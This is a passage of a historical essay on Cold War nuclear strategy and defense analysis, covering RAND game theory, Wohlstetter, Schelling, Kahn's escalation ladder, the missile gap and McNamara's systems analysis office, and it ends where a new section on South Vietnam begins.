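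RAND's mathematicians solved many problems of this kind. Belzer, Dresher and Helmer-Hirschberg (1949), in *Local Defense of Targets of Equal Value*, worked out the best attack and defense when each side knows the other's strength but not its plan. But games that resembled a real campaign were too hard to solve. Dalkey wrote that when both sides could attack and defend, the problem looked hopeless even with the most powerful computers. Nuclear war was also not zero-sum, because both sides could lose disastrously. By his account, these two difficulties reduced military work on game theory to "a trickle".

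### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In January 1950 Melvin Dresher and his RAND colleague Merrill Flood tried out a game in which the players' interests partly coincided. The mathematician Albert Tucker later gave it a story about two prisoners. Each does better by informing on the other, but both do better if both stay silent than if both inform. The game became known as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Their players were the economist Armen Alchian and John Williams, the mathematician who had argued for bringing social scientists to RAND. They played 100 rounds and communicated only through their moves. The table gives the payoffs in cents, with Alchian's first.

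| | Williams cooperates | Williams defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alchian cooperates | 0.5, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Alchian defects | 1, −1 | 0, 0.5 |

Each player earns more in any single round by defecting, whatever the other does. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices in which neither player can gain by changing only his own. In theory, repeating the game 100 times does not change this. Neither player has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so cooperation in round 99 cannot be rewarded, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Dresher's air-war game depended on a known end in the same way.

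If both players had followed the theory, Alchian would have earned nothing and Williams 50 cents. If both had always cooperated, they would have earned 50 cents and a dollar. *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (Roth, 1993) reports that they actually earned 40 and 65 cents, which is possible only if they cooperated together in exactly 60 rounds. In total, Alchian cooperated 68 times and Williams 78. According to an account on Econlib (2013), Williams (the mathematician) tried to cooperate first, Alchian (the economist) was slow to respond, and cooperation broke down just before the end.

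Flood and Dresher thought the result counted against the idea that people tend to play equilibrium strategies. Flood (1958) proposed in *Some Experimental Games* that players look for a way to split the difference. John Nash, whose equilibrium they were testing, objected that they had really run one long game with 100 moves. He wrote that in a long game, the strategy of cooperating until the other player defects, and then defecting forever, is very close to equilibrium. He was more surprised by how badly the two players had done, and remarked that one "would have thought them more rational".

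One pair of players cannot show how people generally play the prisoner's dilemma, and later experiments disagreed with one another. Lave (1960), in *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, attributed the contradictions largely to differences in technique. Still, the game gave strategists a clear picture of an arms race, in which each country might prefer to arm whatever the other does, although both would be safer and richer if neither did. The theory could not supply the size of the payoffs for real governments, or a reason to think that governments saw them the same way.

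### Wohlstetter's six hurdles

The most influential essay on deterrence in these years, Wohlstetter's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), contained no game theory. It reached a wide public through the journal *Foreign Affairs*. Wohlstetter argued that many politicians and writers were dangerously mistaken in believing that nuclear war had become almost impossible because both sides had the bomb. As in the basing studies, deterrence depended on a second strike, the retaliation that the attacked side can still carry out.

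He listed six hurdles that a retaliatory force has to clear:

- It must operate for years at a cost the country can afford, without too many accidents or false alarms.
- It must survive the enemy's attack.
- Leaders must be able to decide to retaliate and get the order through.
- The bombers or missiles must reach enemy territory, with enough fuel to complete the mission.
- They must get past fighters and antiaircraft missiles.
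- They must destroy their targets in spite of shelters or evacuation.

Suppose a hypothetical country has 200 bombers, and 30 percent of them survive an attack. Of the survivors, 80 percent receive their orders, 80 percent of those have enough fuel, half of those get past the defenses, and 80 percent of those destroy their targets. About 15 of the original 200 bombers therefore succeed. Buying 200 more would raise this to about 31, but protecting the original force so that 90 percent survived would raise it to about 46.

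Every weapon had weaknesses. Submarines carrying Polaris missiles would be hard to find, but orders might not reach them. Their missiles were too small to carry many decoys, and the warheads would do less against shelters. Wohlstetter estimated that five half-megaton weapons could kill half the people in an unsheltered city of 900,000, but that it might take about 60 if they had good shelters. The enemy would also look for each system's weakest point. He complained that Western writers imagined clumsy Soviet attacks that gave plenty of warning, which he called "Western-preferred Soviet strategies".

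In "The Delicate Balance of Terror", Albert Wohlstetter concluded that deterrence was feasible but difficult, and that the United States might lack it at some critical moments in the 1960s. If each side could destroy the other's forces by striking first, the situation would resemble a gun duel, in which waiting is extremely risky. He also admitted that the remedies had drawbacks. A deterrent strategy assumes a rational enemy, and keeping weapons dispersed and ready makes an accidental war somewhat more likely.

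Other strategists favored "minimum deterrence", arguing that a fairly small force was enough. Wohlstetter disagreed, partly because he thought the Soviet Union might accept tens of millions of deaths in a desperate situation, since it had recovered from more than 20 million in the Second World War. His calculations could not show whether Soviet leaders would accept such losses.

The Air Force drew its own lesson from Wohlstetter's argument. In 1959 Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* introduced it with a call for deterrent strength that was "overwhelming — not marginal", although Wohlstetter had written that building up weapons to match the enemy's missed the point.

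### Schelling on threats and bargaining

Thomas Schelling was more interested in how a threat affects the person who receives it. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up his own freedom to choose. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to one buyer and $15,000 to anyone else. The price could fall anywhere between those amounts. But if the buyer makes an enforceable bet that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, then paying $17,000 would cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him. The seller knows this and does best to accept $16,000.

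A buyer's bet that he will not pay more than a certain price works only if the seller learns of it in time and has not made a similar bet. If both have made such bets, there is no sale. American troops in Europe could not have stopped a Soviet invasion, but they made the American promise to defend Europe more believable in the same way, because their deaths would have made it very hard for a president to stay out of the war.

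Schelling later distinguished deterrence from compellence, his word for using threats or force to make an opponent do something or stop something it is already doing. A government that wants to deter can announce where the line is and wait. To compel, it usually has to start doing harm and continue until the opponent gives way, and it has to say what would make it stop. The opponent also has to back down in public, which is harder than never having acted. The distinction mattered for the bombing of North Vietnam.

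Hardly anyone would believe a nuclear threat that required a government to destroy itself over a distant city. Schelling's answer was the "threat that leaves something to chance", a chapter in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960, reissued as Schelling 1980). Instead of threatening to start a nuclear war on purpose, a government can take steps that make the situation harder to control, and leave the opponent to decide whether the risk is worth it. History News Network illustrates this with two people tied together at the edge of a cliff, where a prize goes to whoever holds out longer. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but one of them can start dancing near the edge.

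This contest depends on how much risk of war each country will accept. If losing a dispute does a country 10 units of harm and a nuclear war does it 1,000, it should accept up to a 1 percent chance of war (10/1,000) before giving in. If the dispute matters three times as much to its opponent, the opponent should accept up to 3 percent and can win by raising the risk to 2 percent. But these numbers are invented, and each government has to guess how much the dispute matters to the other. If each thinks it cares more, both will keep raising the risk.

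In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) examined how two rational players might reason their way into a war that neither wants. In his example, an armed householder meets an armed burglar at night. Both might prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. Schelling, who had trained as a macroeconomist, asked whether such fears multiply each other as spending does in an economy.

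In a much simpler version of Thomas Schelling's model of surprise attack, each side in a crisis has a 1 percent chance of attacking for its own reasons, and adds half a percentage point for every point of danger it sees on the other side. Each side's fear raises the other's until both settle at a 2 percent chance of attacking. If each adds 0.9 of a point, they settle at 10 percent, and if each adds a full point, the fear never stops growing. A country whose forces can survive an attack has less reason to respond so sharply. It followed that Americans should want the Soviet Union's missiles, as well as their own, to be safe from attack.

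Schelling also looked for limits that enemies could keep to without an agreement. In one of his informal experiments, which Roth describes, two people had to divide $100 without communicating and got nothing if their claims added up to more than $100. Nearly everyone claimed $50. Schelling thought limits in war work in a similar way, so "no nuclear weapons" is easier to keep to than "only small ones". Wohlstetter likewise wanted clear breaks between a local war and an all-out one.

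### Kahn's types of deterrence and his ladder

Kahn had spent eleven years on weapons and strategy at RAND, and his *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) went further than Wohlstetter or Schelling into what would happen if deterrence failed. He divided deterrence into three types by what each was meant to prevent. Type I is meant to prevent a direct attack on the United States, and it requires the ability to strike back after one. Type II is meant to prevent extreme provocations, such as an invasion of Western Europe, by threatening a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. Type III is meant to prevent smaller provocations by making sure that a limited response would leave the opponent worse off.

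The division exposed a difficulty in American policy. A president who threatened to answer an invasion of Europe with nuclear weapons was threatening a first strike, and the Soviet Union would then retaliate. Kahn concluded that the threat was believable only if the country could survive the retaliation, so he wanted fallout shelters and plans for recovery. He published a table of possible results, from 2 million American dead and one year of economic recovery to 160 million dead and a hundred years. Many readers found the table monstrous. Kahn replied that the differences between these outcomes mattered, which is hard to dispute. But nobody had ever rebuilt a country after a nuclear war, so his recovery times were guesses.

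He also proposed an escalation ladder, which divides conflict into steps from diplomatic crisis to all-out nuclear war. The best-known version, in *On Escalation* (1965), has 44 rungs. It begins with an "ostensible crisis", reaches "barely nuclear war" at rung 15 and ends with "spasm or insensate war". Six thresholds divide the rungs into groups, including one for the deliberate use of nuclear weapons and one for attacks on cities. A side that has the advantage at one rung can move there and leave its opponent to choose between losing and climbing higher.

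Kahn presented his escalation ladder as a metaphor and noted that countries could skip rungs or climb down. The ladder gave planners terms for the options between surrender and annihilation, and researchers have since used it to score the behavior of AI models in war games. But Kahn chose the order of the rungs himself, and an opponent who did not recognize them might take a limited nuclear attack as the start of an unlimited one.

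### The missile gap

The Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957 convinced many Americans that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental missiles than the United States. In 1958 the American intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have its first ten in 1959, and thought it could have 100 about a year later and 500 within two or three years. In February 1960 the agencies estimated that it would have 140 to 200 on launchers by the middle of 1961. John Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" that year.

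Analysts had little direct evidence for the forecasts. They reasoned from what Soviet factories could produce, and Nikita Khrushchev's boasts encouraged them. American satellites began to photograph the Soviet Union in August 1960, and in September 1961 a new estimate put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. The true number was probably lower, because the first Soviet missile was huge and clumsy and the Soviet government had decided to wait for better ones. The United States already had dozens of intercontinental missiles, several Polaris submarines and well over a thousand bombers. Wohlstetter and Hoffman had calculated in 1954 that a Soviet attack on the bombers would need about 150 missiles.

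Wohlstetter could fairly say that his argument did not depend on a missile gap. In "The Delicate Balance of Terror" he had called the race to match Soviet numbers a confusion, and a small force can still threaten badly protected bombers. But he had also told readers to expect a vast increase in the attack the Soviet Union could deliver with little warning, and that increase came much later than he implied. According to Daniel Ellsberg's later account, colleagues at RAND mostly did not believe the new figure, and it hardly changed the direction of their work.

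The estimate also reversed the roles in the theory, since the vulnerable force in late 1961 was the Soviet one. According to the gun-duel argument, the United States should have been strongly tempted to strike first, especially during that year's Berlin crisis. A few officials did study a first strike, but Kennedy did not order one. The study could not rule out millions of American deaths from the few Soviet weapons that might survive, and that possibility seems to have mattered more than the likelihood of success. This is some evidence for minimum deterrence, at least where the potential attacker is an American president.

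### Critics and replies

Anatol Rapoport, a mathematical psychologist at the University of Michigan, knew game theory well and ran Prisoner's Dilemma experiments. In *Strategy and Conscience* (1964) he objected that strategists invented the numbers their conclusions depended on. Nobody can observe how often nuclear wars start, so a "2 percent risk" is not a measurement, and there is no known way to measure the value of a destroyed country.

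Dalkey's paper unintentionally shows how the choice of payoffs can change a model's result. He first modeled a nuclear war in which each side can aim at the other's weapons or its cities. Attacking weapons cannot save a country whose enemy attacks cities, so each side does at least as well by attacking cities, and the war ends in mutual destruction. Dalkey then kept the weapons the same but changed the payoffs so that each side's concern rises steeply as its own damage approaches a critical level. His symmetrical case now had a stable solution in which each side sends 37.5 percent of its force against the other's weapons and neither suffers critical damage. He said the new payoffs were probably a vast oversimplification.

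Wohlstetter replied in a 1964 essay that Rapoport had the wrong target, since strategists seldom used game theory in their studies. Dalkey's account of the trickle supports him. In *Theory and Opposed-Systems Design* (1968), Wohlstetter described his own work as "grubby, highly specific" research into technologies, operations and costs. In *On the Value of Overseas Bases* (1960), for example, he answered a general who thought that missiles on Okinawa could hit Soviet launchers before they fired. A Soviet missile would take about 24 minutes to reach San Francisco, and radar could not see it for the first 11. A second missile, timed to hit Okinawa at the same moment, would launch about three minutes after the first came into radar view. The American missiles could not reach the launcher in three minutes. Anyone with a map could repeat this calculation. The number of Soviet missiles could not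 be checked this way, and on that question Rapoport's complaint applies to systems analysis as much as to games.

Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar of international relations, criticized the assumption of rationality. He wrote in *The Control of the Arms Race* (1961) that the "strategic man" of deterrence theory turns out to be "a university professor of unusual intellectual subtlety". Schelling accepted that real leaders are confused and badly informed. In *The Strategy of Conflict* he defended rationality as a productive starting point for a theory, whose accuracy could be judged later, and he argued that theorists could not work out how people bargain without experiments. He also pointed out that a reputation for being unreasonable can make a threat more believable. These arguments defend the theory well as a way of thinking, but they give much less support to a policy that relies on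 the opponent following the same reasoning during a crisis.

Philip Green, an American political scientist, argued in *Deadly Logic* (1966) that deterrence theorists passed off political choices as technical ones by taking Soviet hostility as given and then calculating which weapons it called for. Wohlstetter had, however, discussed disarmament, arguing that an agreement to keep only small, unprotected forces would be dangerous because a few hidden weapons would give the cheater an overwhelming advantage. He had also listed situations that might drive the Soviet Union to attack, such as a revolt in Eastern Europe. But Green's criticism holds in that Wohlstetter did not study how likely these situations were or how American policy might affect them.

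Bernard Brodie had what he called a "rugged friendship" with Schelling, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *On Schelling and the Fallacy of Positive Doctrines*, but he came to think that his economist colleagues knew too little history and politics. In *Escalation and the Nuclear Option*, he treated the Soviet Union's past behavior as a better guide to escalation than a list of things an opponent could do. The Soviet Union had blockaded Berlin in 1948 and 1949 and put pressure on the city again in 1958 and 1961, and each time it had been reluctant to push too hard.

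### Evidence from a war that did not happen

A war shows that deterrence has failed, but the absence of war doesn't show that it worked, because the opponent may never have meant to attack. By 1961 the United States and the Soviet Union had avoided a nuclear war for twelve years. The reason might have been Wohlstetter's protected bombers, the mere existence of the bomb, the memory of the Second World War, a lack of Soviet interest in attacking, or luck.

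Years of peace provide little evidence for choosing between these explanations. Suppose the chance of a Soviet attack is 0.5 percent a year with a sound deterrent and 2 percent without one. The probability of fifteen years without an attack would then be about 93 percent with the deterrent and 74 percent without it. Someone who initially gave a 50 percent chance that the deterrent was needed should move only to about 56 percent. Dalkey made the same point about military theory in general when he wrote that its ultimate test, actual fighting, is "much too rare" and that maneuvers are a doubtful substitute.

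Crises are better evidence, because in Berlin the Soviet Union clearly wanted something and stopped short of war. It was cautious in 1948, when the United States had a few dozen atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had none, and again in 1961, when both had hydrogen bombs. If Soviet leaders behaved much the same under such different conditions, perhaps deterrence did not require everything on Wohlstetter's list. But the American monopoly had not prevented the blockade, and three episodes in one city are weak evidence of how a leader would act if he believed he was about to be attacked.

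Without waiting for better evidence, the Kennedy administration sped up Polaris and Minuteman in 1961. Minuteman was a missile that the Air Force would keep in underground silos. Failing to protect American nuclear forces could have been far worse than protecting them needlessly. American forces then became harder to destroy, so nobody could observe how the Soviet Union would have behaved if those forces had stayed vulnerable.

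## Systems analysis in McNamara's Pentagon, 1961 to 1968

The decision to speed up Polaris and Minuteman did not settle how many missiles the country needed, and when Robert McNamara took over the Pentagon in January 1961, it had no regular way to work that out. Alain Enthoven, who ran McNamara's Systems Analysis office, described the old arrangement in an interview with the Boston broadcaster WGBH. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, decided what forces the country required without looking at the cost, while the comptroller managed the money and stayed out of military questions. So nobody was responsible for asking whether the Navy's submarines could do some of the work of the Air Force's bombers.

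### Budgeting by purpose

Charles Hitch's remedy was the Planning, Programming and Budgeting System, which he had running within about a year. In the planning stage, officers and civilian analysts compared ways of meeting a military objective several years ahead. In the programming stage, officials entered McNamara's choices in a single list of approved forces, with bombers, Minuteman and Polaris grouped under nuclear retaliation, whichever service owned them. In the budgeting stage, officials estimated the cost of the next year's part of the list and asked Congress for the money.

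The list, known as the five-year program, projected costs five years ahead and forces eight years ahead. This mattered because spending on a new weapon is low in its first years, before it is built in quantity. In American Heritage's *Why the Military Can't Get the Figures Right*, Enthoven complained that the services would tell Congress a weapon cost $1 billion when they knew it would cost $10 billion. His office made its own estimates, which were considerably higher for some weapons.

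Each year McNamara's staff explained the reasoning behind the program in Draft Presidential Memoranda. Glenn Kent, an Air Force officer and analyst who worked on them, called them a marvel of clear thinking in *Thinking About America's Defense* (2008), though he joked that they were not drafts, did not go to the president and were not memoranda. Enthoven wrote the section on nuclear forces, which ran to about 30 pages and covered objectives, strategy and the forces to carry it out. McNamara went through the text line by line. The Joint Chiefs commented on it but had no veto.

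The B-70 was an early test of the new approach. The Air Force wanted this bomber to fly at three times the speed of sound and higher than any bomber before it. Eisenhower had already cut back the project in 1959. McNamara's analysts compared the B-70 with missiles that could hit the same targets, whereas the Air Force tended to compare it with older bombers. The analysts wanted a force that could survive a surprise attack and strike back, and the B-70 did badly by that measure because it would sit on a few bases that Soviet missiles could destroy. The Air Force argued that a commander could launch bombers on warning and call them back after a false alarm. Enthoven replied that bombers had to take off on warning because they were so vulnerable on the ground.

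In 1961 McNamara limited the B-70 bomber program to development. The Air Force took its case to Congress, where in 1962 the House Armed Services Committee threatened to order him to spend $491 million on the bomber that year instead of the $171 million he had requested. McNamara estimated that about 150 aircraft would cost over $10 billion, and Kennedy talked the committee's chairman out of the order. The Air Force got two experimental planes for around $1.5 billion. Limiting the program was probably the right decision, since Soviet missiles had already shot down a high-flying U-2 in 1960 and the United States soon had large numbers of Minuteman missiles. But the analysts' case was easier to make because Eisenhower had already tried to stop the plane.

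### The single war plan

McNamara also inherited a new plan for using the weapons already in service. Until 1960 the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Navy and the NATO commands each planned their own nuclear strikes with little coordination. Kent, then a colonel, proposed a Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP, which officers from all the services would write together in Omaha under SAC's commander. The Army and Navy objected that SAC overestimated how many bombers would get through. They also thought SAC exaggerated how hard Soviet factories were to destroy, which would make the country seem to need more weapons.

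To get around the objections, Kent advised General Thomas Power, who commanded SAC, to present the plan only as an assignment of available weapons to aiming points and to ask the critics which assignments they wanted to change. Power accepted all their changes, so in December 1960 he could tell Secretary of Defense Thomas Gates that nobody disputed the plan itself. The Joint Chiefs approved it the next day. Kent thought nobody could settle the arguments about the effects of the strikes. His approach was clever staff work, but it kept the discussion from addressing how much destruction the country wanted.

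George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, visited Omaha in late 1960 and reported that the nuclear war planners there were assigning far more explosive power than they needed. They demanded a very high probability of destroying each target, and they counted damage from blast but not fire. In one well-known account, his staff picked out a Soviet city about the size of Hiroshima and found that the plan assigned it four weapons totaling nearly 8 megatons, roughly 500 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb.

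The first version, SIOP-62, also alarmed McNamara's advisers because it gave the president almost no choice. If the whole force had time to launch, it would deliver more than 3,200 weapons against about 1,000 aiming points in the Soviet Union, China and Eastern Europe, whether or not China had taken part in the war. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on the review, later wrote that the Joint Chiefs expected the attack to kill 275 million people in the Soviet Union and China at once, and 325 million within six months.

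### Sparing the cities

William Kaufmann had worked out an alternative at RAND, and he briefed McNamara on it soon after the new secretary took office. It combined counterforce with Schelling's idea that enemies can bargain during a war. The United States would attack Soviet bombers, missiles and bases first, avoid cities as far as it could, and hold back enough weapons, mostly on submarines, to destroy the cities later. Soviet leaders would then have a reason to spare American cities, because their own would still be at risk.

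McNamara announced the policy on June 9, 1962, in a commencement address at the University of Michigan that Air & Space Forces Magazine later republished as *McNamara's "No Cities" Speech*. He said the aim in a nuclear war should be to destroy the enemy's military forces, not his civilian population. The speech caused an uproar, and he soon stopped emphasizing the idea.

The counterforce doctrine had several weaknesses. It depended on Soviet cooperation, but many Soviet bases were near cities, and Soviet leaders had far fewer weapons to use in a long exchange. An attack on missiles also works best before they have been fired, so the doctrine looked to Moscow and some allies like preparation for a first strike. It also set no limit on spending, because every new Soviet missile was another target, and the Air Force used it to argue for more missiles and bombers. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's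 *In the Shadow of MAD*, Kaufmann recalled McNamara repeatedly asking him, "What's the ceiling on this thing?"

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 probably hardened McNamara's doubts. Deborah Shapley's biography *Promise and Power* reports that he privately decided during the crisis that even one Soviet warhead on an American city was unacceptable. The United States then had many times more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union, and was about as able to fight the kind of war Kaufmann described as it ever would be. If McNamara could not accept the loss of one city, a strategy that expected to lose only a few offered him little.

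Counterforce remained in the war plans. The revised SIOP gave the president several options, including attacks on military targets alone, and the United States continued to aim most of its weapons at such targets. McNamara dropped counterforce only as a reason for buying more weapons.

### Assured destruction

The replacement was assured destruction, the ability to inflict a stated level of damage on the attacker's society after absorbing a first strike. The Department of Defense's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War* quotes a statement that the aim was to be able to destroy the Soviet Union, China and communist Eastern Europe "as national societies". That phrase was too vague for analysts to calculate how many weapons were needed, so McNamara settled on numbers. By 1968 the standard was the destruction of 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry.

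*How Much Is Enough?* (Enthoven and Smith, 1971) contains the calculation behind it. Enthoven and Smith assumed a Soviet population of 247 million in 1972 and estimated the damage that different numbers of delivered one-megaton warheads would do. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Warheads delivered | Soviet deaths (millions) | Share of population | Share of industry destroyed | Extra deaths per additional 100 warheads (millions) |
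|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 | 15% | 59% | 37 |
| 200 | 52 | 21% | 72% | 15 |
| 400 | 74 | 30% | 76% | 11 |
| 800 | 96 | 39% | 77% | 5.5 |
| 1,200 | 109 | 44% | 77% | 3.3 |
| 1,600 | 116 | 47% | 77% | 1.8 |

Industry is concentrated in few cities, so after the first 400 warheads there is almost no industry left to hit. Deaths keep rising for longer, though each extra warhead kills fewer people because it falls on a smaller place. Enthoven called this the "flat of the curve", where more missiles destroy little more. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on these figures adds that people debated them publicly at the time and that McNamara used them in his annual statements to Congress.

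To calculate the number of missiles needed from the table, an analyst has to work backward through losses like those on Wohlstetter's list of hurdles. If, to use an invented figure, 43 percent of the missiles survive a Soviet attack, work properly and get past the defenses, 400 delivered warheads require about 930 missiles. If better protection raises the share to 58 percent, the number falls to about 690. The main strength of this calculation is that it accounts for survival, the concern of the basing studies.

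The threshold is much harder to justify. According to the table, 200 warheads already meet its lower end. McNamara's staff wanted bombers, land-based missiles and submarines each to be able to deliver 400 megatons on their own. This insured against the failure of any two and gave both the Air Force and the Navy a continuing role. In his 1967 "Mutual Deterrence" speech, McNamara said that the forces on alert alone carried more than 2,200 weapons. He also said that 400 weapons would kill over a third of the Soviet population and destroy half of its industry, which does not quite match the table.

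Diminishing returns could not determine when to stop buying weapons unless somebody decided what the extra destruction was worth. An economist would normally stop when the last unit costs more than its benefit, but the benefit here was the fear felt by a few Soviet leaders, which the analysts could not measure. Enthoven and Smith openly called the threshold for sufficient destruction McNamara's "judgment". In early 1965 McNamara told Congress that the country should be able to destroy a quarter to a third of the Soviet population and two-thirds of its industry. Three years later he lowered the threshold, although he had no new evidence that Soviet leaders had become easier to deter.

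Kaufmann said in 1996 that assured destruction was "a device to try to fend off the Air Force, primarily", and the sequence of decisions supports him. McNamara settled on 41 Polaris submarines before he adopted the criterion, and the Minuteman force then stayed at 1,000 missiles while the threshold changed. He therefore seems to have used the numbers mainly to defend a force he had already judged sufficient. The curve was still useful because it gave him a reason Congress could understand for refusing the next thousand missiles. He had to set a limit somehow, and "more than the enemy" would have been a worse rule.

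The Soviet Union kept building missiles. One of McNamara's draft memoranda to Johnson forecast that it would have at most about 1,000 intercontinental missiles in 1971, against 1,045 American ones, but it had about 1,500. After overestimating Soviet missiles in the late 1950s, the intelligence agencies were estimating too few. McNamara had prepared for surprises by paying for a spare Minuteman factory, which was cheaper than buying missiles to counter a threat that might not appear.

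### The cost of limiting damage

Assured destruction offered Americans no protection if deterrence failed. In 1964 Harold Brown, the Pentagon's director of research and engineering, told Kent to find out how much the country could limit the damage from a Soviet attack and what that would cost.

Kent's team used census data to rank American places by population and industry, in circles roughly the size that one megaton would destroy. They assumed that Soviet planners would aim each missile where it did the most harm, and would adjust to whatever defenses the Americans built. The team then divided the money among five kinds of protection. They used the economist's rule that the last dollar spent on each should save the same number of people, because otherwise moving money from one to another would save more. To keep 70 percent of Americans alive, the United States would have to spend $28 billion:

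- $12.8 billion on defenses against missiles
- about $6 billion on missiles to attack Soviet forces
- $5.2 billion on civil defense, mainly fallout shelters
- about $3 billion on defenses against bombers
- about $1 billion on hunting submarines

The attacking Soviet force in this example cost $37 billion, so for 70 percent survival the Americans would spend about 80 cents for every Soviet dollar. That figure comes from the published study, which converted Soviet costs at the official exchange rate, a poor guide to what a missile costs. When the team assumed that Soviet missiles cost about as much as American ones, the Americans had to spend about $2 for every Soviet dollar. For 90 percent survival, the ratio was 1.7 on the published figures and probably about 6 on the revised ones. The case against trying to save 90 percent therefore held on both sets of figures, but the case against 70 percent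 depended on the price of Soviet missiles.

After seeing the revised figures, McNamara concluded that the United States would probably lose this race. He added that critics would point out that even 70 percent survival meant more than 60 million dead. According to Kent, he then proposed negotiating a treaty to restrict nationwide defenses, and that year's memorandum no longer listed limiting damage as an objective. The later draft that forecast Soviet missile numbers still considered programs to limit damage in some circumstances, but McNamara rejected the most ambitious option as very expensive and probably infeasible.

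The study gave McNamara his main argument against Nike-X, the missile defense the Joint Chiefs wanted. Enthoven's office also found that a nuclear war would kill enormous numbers of people on both sides whether the United States defended no cities, 25 or 52. A State Department account of the debate describes a "thin" system covering 15 or 25 cities and a "thick" one covering 25 or 50. Residents of the other cities would demand the same protection.

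McNamara lost part of this argument. Johnson wanted to build something because Congress was pressing for a missile defense and an election was approaching. In his September 1967 speech, McNamara explained why a defense against the Soviet Union would only lead it to add missiles, then announced a thin system to protect against China. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defenses. Kent's study deserves some credit for the treaty, though scientists outside the Pentagon had been making similar arguments for years.

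### The TFX

McNamara's best-known procurement failure, the Tactical Fighter Experimental (TFX), began as a sensible attempt to avoid paying for two planes. In 1961 the Air Force wanted a long-range strike aircraft that could fly very fast at low altitude. The Navy wanted a carrier-based plane that could defend its ships by circling for hours with large missiles. McNamara ordered a single design for both services and expected to save about $1 billion.

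Boeing and General Dynamics competed for the contract through four rounds, and the services' evaluators preferred Boeing. In November 1962 McNamara chose General Dynamics, because its two versions shared more parts and he thought its cost estimates more realistic. The Senate investigated the decision for years. The plane, by then known as the F-111, grew too heavy for the Navy, which abandoned its version in 1968 after seven aircraft. The government had planned to buy about 1,700 planes for about $6 billion. By 1970 it expected to pay nearly $8 billion for a little over 500, which raised the average cost per plane from about $3.5 million to about $15 million. After a bad start, the Air Force version became a useful night bomber.

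The number of shared parts was a proxy for a goal that could not be counted directly. Shared parts save money only if both services can use the plane, and the TFX had to meet conflicting design requirements. Enthoven's office seems to have had little to do with the choice, so the TFX is better evidence about McNamara's confidence than about systems analysis. Hitch's warning about seizing on the first plausible criterion still applies.

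Sharing a plane between services worked well in another case, when the Pentagon stopped buying F-105s and had the Air Force buy the Navy's F-4 instead. Enthoven argued in *Military Vs. Civilian* that the F-105 was mainly a nuclear bomber, that the F-4 was safer and better in a non-nuclear war, and that many Air Force pilots privately agreed. The F-4 was already flying when the Air Force adopted it, so the analysts were comparing two existing aircraft rather than judging a design on paper.

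Better estimates could not stop contractors from bidding dishonestly. For the C-5A transport plane, McNamara tried to fix the price of development and production in one contract. Lockheed won with a bid far below its real costs, expecting to renegotiate later, and ran into serious financial trouble. Enthoven still thought the contract was the right idea. He considered Boeing's losing bid more honest, and Boeing built the similarly large 747 with its own money, on time and at its estimated cost.

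### Officers and analysts

In 1963 Thomas White, a retired Air Force chief of staff, said he was profoundly apprehensive about the "pipe-smoking, tree-full-of-owls type" of defense intellectual. Officers complained that young civilians with no experience of combat were overruling men who had spent their lives in it. Colonel Carter recalled, in a letter published in American Heritage's *Military Vs. Civilian*, that most of the military staff had at first supported the analysts' goals. He thought the analysts found it too hard to get savings out of Congress and, after about a year, took over the work of generals and admirals instead.

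Enthoven's manner was part of the trouble. Time's *Defense*, a profile of him at 32, described generals exploding at his "dispassionate, cold analysis", although an admiral who worked with him found that calling him "Professor" made him laugh. Enthoven told an audience at the Naval War College that choosing weapons had to become an intellectual process rather than an emotional one. According to a much-repeated story, when a general cited his own experience, Enthoven replied that he had fought just as many nuclear wars as the general.

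His more serious answer was that people favor the tools they trained with. When officers divided up the budget, the admirals argued for aircraft carriers and the generals for bombers, and nobody argued for a new weapon like Polaris. He thought doctors and professors were no different. But economists also favor their own tools, and their cost comparisons might leave out a weapon's value in some unforeseen war, which an officer might notice.

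Enthoven's best evidence that outsiders could help was his office's count of Soviet troops in Europe. Official comparisons gave the Soviet Union about 175 divisions and the United States 16, so NATO seemed bound to lose a conventional war and had to rely on nuclear weapons. But the Soviet army had about two million men, only about twice as many as the American army. Counting everyone in each army, that was about 11,000 men per Soviet division and more than 60,000 per American division. Enthoven's analysts counted soldiers, guns and tanks and found that the two sides had about the same number of troops in central Europe. He admitted, however, that NATO's forces were badly organized and short of ammunition. When he pressed the British defense minister, Denis Healey, to stock more than three days' supply, Healey told him that the war would be over in three days.

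The officers won some of the arguments too. In the later 1960s three of the analysts reported to McNamara that SAC's war planning was incompetent. They called it "ridiculous" to assign 200 warheads to 40 suspected missile defense sites near Tallinn, Estonia. Kent, asked to rebut them, concentrated on that one word. He assumed an attack of 1,000 warheads and 15 interceptors at each site, each with an 80 percent chance of stopping a warhead. If no warheads were aimed at the sites, 520 would get through to other targets. With four aimed at each site, 696 would get through, and with the five SAC had assigned, 694.

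The analysts refused to "get in a numbers game", and their report went no further. Kent had expected them to challenge the guess of 15 interceptors per site. With five per site, his method gives an optimum of only one or two warheads. Intelligence agencies later concluded that the Tallinn system was meant to shoot down aircraft, so the sites had probably never threatened missiles. Kent's arithmetic was right and the analysts' suspicion of overkill was reasonable, but they had not done the work to support it.

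The Systems Analysis office lost much of its power when Richard Nixon became president in 1969. His Secretary of Defense, Melvin Laird, ended the Draft Presidential Memoranda and let the services take the lead again in proposing forces.

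## Modernization theory and the villages of South Vietnam, 1958 to 1967

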